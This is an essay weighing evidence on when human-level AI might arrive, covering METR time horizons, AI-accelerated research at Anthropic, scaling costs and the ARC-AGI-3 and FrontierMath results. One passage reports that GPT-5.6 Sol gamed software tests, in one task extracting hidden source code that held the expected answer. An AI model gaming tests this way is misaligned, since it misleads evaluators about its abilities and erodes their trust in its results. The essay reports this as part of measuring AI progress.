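A conversation ordinarily doesn't change a language model's parameters, so anything a user tells it goes only into the context window, the text the model can process at one time. When the conversation ends, that information is lost unless other software saves it and supplies it later.

Engineers can't solve this just by continuing to train the network. Its skills share parameters, so adjusting those parameters for new work can damage what it learned earlier, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old training data with the new reduces the damage, but each update then takes more computation.

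Many AI assistants now keep written notes and search them, which may be enough for facts, such as that a certain supplier always invoices twice. Skills are harder to write down, and an apprentice carpenter who could only read yesterday's notes each morning would learn slowly. The obstacle would be gone if a system that had worked in one office for six months clearly outperformed a fresh copy of itself there, without engineers retraining it and without getting worse at anything else.

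Language models also need far more examples than people do. In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that a typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 400,000 years to read at twelve hours a day. A child hears a tiny fraction of that much language before speaking fluently. Each training example changes a model's parameters only slightly, so the model usually needs many examples of a pattern to learn it.

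The comparison is a little unfair, because a child starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A trained model can also learn an invented word or an unfamiliar format from two or three examples in its context window. A fairer test is how quickly a model masters something new after training. If models learned to play a complicated game invented next year as well as people do, in as few rounds, this obstacle would be gone too.

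### Errors over long chains of steps

Suppose a system must complete 100 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and fails if any step is wrong. If the errors are independent, its chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Over 1,000 steps it is about one in 23,000. LeCun used a calculation of this kind in 2023 to argue that language models, which produce text one token at a time, must drift away from correct answers as the answers get longer.

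The calculation assumes that nobody notices an error. Now suppose that the system checks each step, that the check catches a share *c* of the errors and never rejects correct work, and that the system repeats a rejected step until it passes. The chance that a step ends up right becomes

p = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − c))

and the chance of finishing *n* steps is pⁿ.

| Share of errors caught | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
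|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

If a check catches nine in ten of a system's errors, the system can work about ten times as long with the same chance of success, and it has to repeat only about one step in a hundred. Compounding error therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how long a system can work, because the limit depends on how many errors the system can detect and undo.

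Programmers can easily catch many errors by running their code. Mistaken assumptions are much harder to catch, because the system may use the same assumption to check its work. Karpathy complained that coding agents made wrong assumptions and kept building on them, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, also cannot be undone.

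The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that AI agents' results on tasks of different lengths roughly fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. If that is right, a system that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Unreliability on long tasks would no longer be an obstacle if a system could finish 99 out of 100 unfamiliar, week-long projects without anyone correcting it.

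### The physical world

LeCun's case for world models starts from a comparison between a language model and a four-year-old, which Kiến Thức sets out in *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. The model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of roughly three bytes each. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in around two megabytes a second through the eyes:

20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

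16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

By this estimate, one small child has seen more data than the model has read. But bytes are a poor measure of learning, because a child staring at a blank wall still takes in two megabytes a second, and children born blind grow up as intelligent as anyone else. The argument is stronger when it is about the kind of data, because people seldom write down what everyone can see, such as how a full cup moves when someone pushes it near the rim.

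LeCun's proposed remedy is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It compresses what a system observes into an internal description and learns to predict the description of what comes next. The description can leave out details such as the exact movement of each leaf in the wind, so the system doesn't have to predict them.

Brooks thinks robots need more than a good picture of the world. He distinguishes being situated, or responding directly to one's surroundings, from being embodied, or having a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that present training methods ignore forces and inertia and treat robots as "just apps with legs and arms". The internet holds trillions of words but no comparable record of what fingertips feel while buttoning a shirt. He expects robots in ordinary use to remain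 far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

A system with poor hands could still count as AGI in the cognitive sense, but not as HLMI, like the desk-work system that cannot repair a sink. A robot that passed the test Brooks proposed in 2018, by getting around almost any home despite steps, clutter and narrow gaps, would be good evidence that the obstacle had gone. For evidence about hands, it should also open unfamiliar doors and put away the shopping, with no remote operator.

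### Data, computing power and Ord's slowdown

Language models get better as companies spend more computation on training them, but each further gain costs more than the last. In a 2020 study, researchers at OpenAI found that

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where *C* is the computation used in training and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much computation, or about a million times. Small reductions in loss have brought large gains in ability, so the formula does not show that ability will stall. Marcus points out, though, that such scaling laws are only observed trends and could end, as he says Moore's law did.

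The supply of training text is also limited. Xataka cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that the internet holds about 300 trillion tokens of good public text and that models could run out of new text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have responded partly by using more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This produces new data, but it works best where a computer can check the answers. Chips and electricity also limit growth. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year, it would rise from $1 billion to $243 billion in five years.

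Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027, and he has argued that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of computation. He studied charts that OpenAI published in 2024 for o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. To raise its score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80%, o1 had to use about 100 times as much computation while answering. Ord estimates that the same rise through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training.

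Companies could afford large increases in reinforcement learning at first because it was a small part of the training bill. Once it costs as much as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the whole bill by 5.5. Longer reasoning adds a cost every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for a training run only once.

Epoch's price data are the best reply to the worry about inference cost, the cost of using a model. In 2025 Epoch found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task and the level. Even at the slowest of these rates, a job that costs $1,000 to run today would cost less than $2 in three years.

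Both can be right, because Epoch measured how quickly existing abilities get cheaper, while Ord is concerned with how much the next ability will cost. If each new ability is expensive at first but soon becomes cheap, high inference costs delay its wide use by a year or two and do little to stop progress. High costs would be a more serious obstacle if the starting price rose so fast that companies could no longer afford to develop or test the next system. Steady gains through 2027 and 2028, without an equally steep rise in spending for each gain, would be strong evidence against Ord's forecast.

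### Slow adoption

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of useful products, and the spread of those products through society. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they rearranged their buildings, machines and workforces around it, which took about forty years.

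Self-driving taxis show that a service that works well on an ordinary day may still need staff, rules and emergency plans before a city can depend on it. Waymo, the leading American service, operated in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, its cars sent remote staff so many requests to confirm what to do at darkened traffic lights that a backlog formed, and waiting cars blocked busy junctions.

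According to Hanania in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the wider economy fits this view so far. He thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, so he finds the lack of large effects on growth and jobs even more puzzling.

Slow adoption cannot delay HLMI, which depends only on what is feasible, but it could delay AGI indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers learn how to make a product reliable from its real use, and that this learning is slow where mistakes are dangerous. This obstacle would disappear if hospitals, courts and insurers began letting new systems make serious decisions without human sign-off within a year or two of good evidence that they worked.

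### How the sceptics' dates have turned out

Brooks is the easiest sceptic to check, because he published a table of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every year since. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a vehicle into a house before 2025. That prediction held, and there had still been no plausible demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks (2026) in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event happens before the stated year, so it holds even if the event never happens.

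He was too optimistic about conversation. He expected that by 2025 people would be using an agent that could carry long-term context without falling into repetitive patterns. He now says that language models solved the repetition but still lack the right kind of memory.

His prediction about taxis looks too pessimistic, and I would score it as a miss or very close to one. He said that no driverless service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he was writing that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He does not count the prediction as a failure, because remote staff help the cars and the stopping places are less flexible than a human driver's. But the objection about staff is harder to sustain now that he allows services with remote operators to count towards a separate prediction about fifty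 cities.

In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and Marcus offered to bet a million dollars that Musk was wrong. Musk did not reply, and the date passed without such a system, as Marcus (2026) recalls in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Marcus also predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5 would be a disappointment. Many users did complain when it came out in August 2025, but his prediction was more accurate about the model's reception than about where the technology was going.

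In October 2025 Karpathy said that useful agents would take a decade, not a year. But by early 2026 he was saying that coding agents had barely worked before December and had since become reliable, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026). One had built him a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, work that he said would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, calls this a complete reversal. The reversal was about coding agents, however, and most of the ten years Karpathy gave for AGI have yet to pass.

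At the end of 2024 Marcus also set the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage ten challenges for AI to meet by the end of 2027. Ordinary people could meet some of them, but only exceptional people could meet the others. In September 2026 Marcus's own count of the number solved was "approximately zero".

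## The view that human-level machines are near

Marcus gave AI until the end of 2027 to meet his ten challenges. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, think there is a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by then. They point to the increasingly long tasks that AI systems can finish, and to signs that these systems already speed up the research that produces their successors.

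### Who expects what

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their milestone for white-collar work, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is close to AGI. A Superhuman AI Researcher is much narrower, since it could be very bad at contract law. An AI could reach either milestone without having goals of its own.

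These dates are new. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Eli Lifland's median estimate was about 2030, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz shares most of their alarm but puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Company leaders describe looser milestones. In January 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, expected AI to outdo nearly everyone at nearly every task within two or three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that superintelligence could be two years away, NDTV reports.

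Demis Hassabis has changed his date several times:

| When he spoke | When he expected AGI |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Even odds by 2030 |
| December 2025 | In five to ten years (2030 to 2035) |
| January 2026 | In five to ten years (2031 to 2036) |
| May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 |
| October 2026 | In two to three years (2028 or 2029) |

During 2026 the middle of his range shifted earlier by about five years. Compared with what he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025, the change is only a year or two. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence to progress in AI agents, and notes that he has admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and economists pay attention.

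His standard is also unclear. In remarks from January that Marcus transcribed, he required the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso and the physical skill of elite athletes. He has since proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 would have to derive general relativity. In 2025 he suggested letting a few hundred leading experts search a system for mistakes for a month or two, according to Infobae's *El director de Google DeepMind señala solo un 50% de probabilidad* (2025). Either he now expects a machine with Einstein's creativity by 2029, or he is using a looser standard than in January.

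All three leaders have a commercial interest in early dates, which help justify enormous spending and attract investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in autumn 2026. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Alphabet chief executive Sundar Pichai said on the company's October earnings call that AI was already speeding up how Google trains and releases models, and that he expected more of this within a year. The leaders' commercial interest is a reason to give their dates less weight, but it does not explain why Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have no AI model to sell, give dates just as early. Amodei has also publicly asked the whole industry to slow down.

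### How METR measures a time horizon

For years, people who expected human-level AI soon relied mainly on a chart from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

1. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, while METR records how long each one takes. The original set combined three collections. One had 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, and another had research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.
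2. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR works out its average success rate on each.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the time horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *h* was about 12 hours. METR's figure for 80% success was only about 70 minutes, which makes *b* roughly 0.6. The same curve gives the model a 20% chance at tasks of about 120 hours.

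A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes rather than work for 12 hours, and it may still fail at some shorter tasks.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these values from METR's series:

| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
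| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Opus 4.6 is the last model with a usable value on that set of tasks, and the confidence interval for that value runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's measurement for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", but METR considers its measurements unreliable at that length.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The human times for the longest new tasks are estimates, so this figure deserves more caution than the earlier ones.

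The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the years counted. METR's first study, in 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months (207 days) for models released since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put it at 89 days since 2024. Kokotajlo then settled on 4 months and Lifland on 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Faisal gives about 3.6 months for the November update.

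### From a working day to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours, the number of doublings needed is

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

At 89 days per doubling, that takes 338 days, or about 11 months. The next table gives the same calculation for both ends of the confidence interval and for 80% success, assuming the 80% horizon doubles at the same pace.

| Starting point, February 2026 | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 4 months each | At 207 days each |
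|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 1.3 | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | 3.8 | 11 months | 15 months | 26 months |
| 5 hours (bottom of the interval) | 5.1 | 15 months | 20 months | 34 months |
| 70 minutes (80% success) | 7.2 | 21 months | 29 months | 49 months |

From the central estimate, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month sometime between January 2027 and April 2028. They would reach them with 80% success between November 2027 and March 2030. Requiring 80% success delays the date more than assuming a four-month doubling time instead of the fastest one.

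The November update roughly supports the middle column. The increase from 12 hours in February to a 40-hour week for a model released in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement may be partly luck.

### Weaknesses in the measurement

Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the older set were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Solving one more or one fewer of them could move a model a long way up or down the chart. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

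Cheating made time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model it had evaluated the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how it counted such attempts, and METR did not treat either figure as reliable. The gap between them is about 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

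The tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some of the differences that METR itself acknowledges. A computer scores every task. No task involves other agents, few require the model to economise on a scarce resource, and few penalise a single mistake. Lee adds that in real workplaces, people may change the goal halfway through and disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

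Two AI companies have now published figures for their own messier work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated in November, gives the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks should succeed on more than half of tasks this short. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist Ramez Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He estimates that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's.

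Part of the gap exists because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A researcher at OpenAI estimating how long a task in her own project would take is probably thinking of a specialist's time.

Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would delay the dates by about 20 months if agents improved as fast on real work as on METR's tasks. Naam's more serious claim is that agents improve more slowly on real work, based on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

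OpenAI's figures for longer tasks appear to give more support to forecasts that human-level machines are near. In October, agents succeeded more often on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. So at that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. The two results are compatible if agents are quickly getting better at hard tasks they used to fail, but only slowly becoming dependable on easy ones. In that case, useful research assistants would arrive soon, but a system that needs no supervision would take longer.

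### From longer tasks to AGI

Even a perfect measurement of software tasks would leave out much of what people do. Reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check a choice of research direction this way, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

METR tested this kind of judgement in its update. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system could keep doubling its time horizon on checkable work for years and still lack this judgement, though it could also acquire it along the way, since longer projects contain more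 decisions that require it.

Forecasters therefore have to guess what horizon would be enough. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of three years for an Automated Coder. In April he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by six months.

Going from 70 minutes to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 10.7 doublings, which at four months each would end in autumn 2029. Kokotajlo's median in April was the middle of 2028, so he must have expected faster growth than a constant four-month doubling time would give.

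By August, Lifland and colleagues were calling the method serviceable but hugely flawed. They doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagreed strongly about whether the doublings should come faster as models improve. They now prefer to estimate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If the uplift is 1.5, the excess over normal speed is 0.5. They estimate how quickly this excess doubles and project it forward to the uplift that an Automated Coder would provide.

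### When AI speeds up AI research

The forecasts for 2027 depend on a feedback loop that AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. A company uses its best model to write code and run experiments, so it finishes the next model sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it is finished sooner still.

The loop can speed research up without running away. Suppose that each new model lets a company do research *s* times as fast, but that the next improvement is *d* times as hard to find. If the first model took a year, the *n*th after it takes

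(d/s)ⁿ years

With *s* = 1.5 and *d* = 1.2, the waits are 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on, and an endless series of models would fit into five years. With *d* = 1.8, the waits grow to 14.4 months and then 17.3, although AI is just as helpful as before. The loop sustains itself only while each model adds more research speed than the next problem takes away, and while it does so without ever more people and chips. (Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time is a case where it fails.)

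Parts of the work that AI can't speed up also limit the gain. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If half of research is coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed of research. Thomas Kwa of METR gives a related reason why a company may produce far more code without its research speeding up as much, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his model.

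METR compared the costs of AI agents and people directly by having six models try to shorten the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which people had already cut the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, for each further 1% improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. Two older models made no real progress. METR ran the test before GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 came out, and based its estimate of the human cost partly on interviews with two contributors.

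### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the AI Futures group's move to 2027 more than any other document. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

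The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI. Only the excess over the old pace counts as acceleration, so AI's contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

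or research about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. By Lifland and colleagues' reckoning, that is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario of a very rapid take-off that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's other analyses put the speed-up between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Naam suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement.

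How much of the acceleration is due to AI is even harder to determine. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it.

Outsiders cannot settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) question how well METR can check a company whose cooperation it depends on. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

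Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By the formula above, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would only double the overall pace, so the polls and METR's estimate needn't conflict. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

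OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, namely what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, that answer means 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, which is again a gain of about 1.7 times. Research would probably speed up by less than that, because doubling a team seldom halves the time a project takes.

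Anthropic drew a line for itself at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe it had reached that point. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

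The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. METR's central figures put Anthropic a little short of the threshold in October, at 1.7, if the threshold counts only the speed-up due to AI, and almost at it, at 1.9, if it counts the overall pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

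A company that works twice as fast as it used to is still far from needing no researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR found no serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the visit.

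The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend heavily on which of METR's numbers is right. Before the report, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A figure of 1.7 is far above that range and a good reason to bring dates forward. But if the overall acceleration is really 1.4, the figure for all developers, and AI again accounts for 80% of it, then AI's contribution is about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt already expected.

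## What present systems show about generality and independence

Forecasts of self-improving AI assume that a system can handle problems that nobody has solved for it. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material kept out of their training, and Jaeger predicts that programs will fail wherever nobody has defined the problem for them. Several tests from 2026 check these predictions almost directly.

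### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a collection of 135 small computer games that test whether a player can learn something new by trying things out. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The games leave out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so facts learned from the internet are of little use. Only 25 are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly work by different rules, so training a model on the public ones should not help much.

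The score depends on how quickly a player learns. For each level it is roughly

(h / a)²

where *h* is the number of actions a typical successful human tester needed and *a* is the number the system needed. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person earns 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many earns 4%. Beyond that, the testers stop the run.

The foundation's claim that people can solve every game means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person would score well below 100%.

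When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% by the ARC Prize Foundation's revised count. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under one set of conditions and 99.9% under another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the higher-scoring conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected that AI would still need far more exploration than people, even once it could finish the games.

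### Why the harness matters

The two scores differ because of the harness, the software that shows a model each new state of the game and carries out its moves. A model's parameters don't change as it plays, so what it retains from earlier moves depends on what the harness gives back to it. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's memory features, which carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarise the history when it gets too long.

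In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. With both problems fixed, Sol scored nearly three times as high on the public games and produced about a sixth as much text. Bigio and Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

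| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | With OpenAI's memory features | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's memory features | Private | 99.9% |

The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain of 54.9 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports often used 99.9% for Astra instead, and admits that TNW's own launch story did too.

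ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. That harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The higher score seems more relevant to whether machines can cope with unfamiliar games, because human testers did not have to forget their reasoning after every move. OpenAI's memory features are also general. It uses them in ChatGPT, and they contain no hints about the games. By contrast, a harness with such hints, which researchers had built for a few public games, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

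Astra's 99.9% run cost an average of about $340 for each of the 55 private games in this test, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

### How new the games were

Developers can prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions by generating thousands of similar puzzles, having a model solve them and training it on the solutions. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier versions of ARC-AGI. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given a grid of plain numbers, it correctly identified the colour each number stands for in ARC puzzles, although nobody had told it the grid was an ARC puzzle.

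Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data, so they can't rule out that the system practised on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Practice would make the result less impressive, but it wouldn't make the private games familiar, and the human testers had presumably played computer games before too. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the material wasn't really absent from training, because every game shares a grid, a set of controls and a few ideas such as objects and movement, but by that standard people rarely face anything new either.

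The result also bears on Jaeger's view that general intelligence requires, among other things, creating new representations of what one has learned. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they affected one another and what it planned to do. Nobody had told it which cells made up an object, and in this respect the games resemble the large worlds in which Jaeger thinks programs are helpless.

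In other respects they are limited environments. A designer fixed the grid and the controls, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end. ARC Prize cites these limits as reasons a near-perfect score does not amount to AGI. OpenAI, by contrast, said at Astra's launch that the model probably marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

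The games are weaker evidence that a model can set its own goals than their designers' terms suggest. The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests and connects it with an agent's "own intrinsic drive", but its standing instructions to every model include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The foundation therefore supplies the goal, and the model has to work out what counts as winning, much as the hospital's system has to work out which waiting times matter.

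### Mathematics that nobody had solved

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of its problems early in 2026, and that Claude Fable 5 solved 88% by the middle of the year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the model of that name. The problems' writers already know the answers, so a sceptic can wonder whether some leaked.

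Testing models on unsolved problems removes most of that worry. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues them online. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom picked 68 that were unsolved in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, up to 72 hours and no internet connection.

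Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, which brought the total to 5 and the cost to over $220,000. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47, but it made 172 attempts on the problems it never solved. The score was low partly because the proofs had to be written in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in the year, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on.

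By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch notes that every model it has tested has a published training cutoff earlier than any of these solutions, so no model could have learned them in training.

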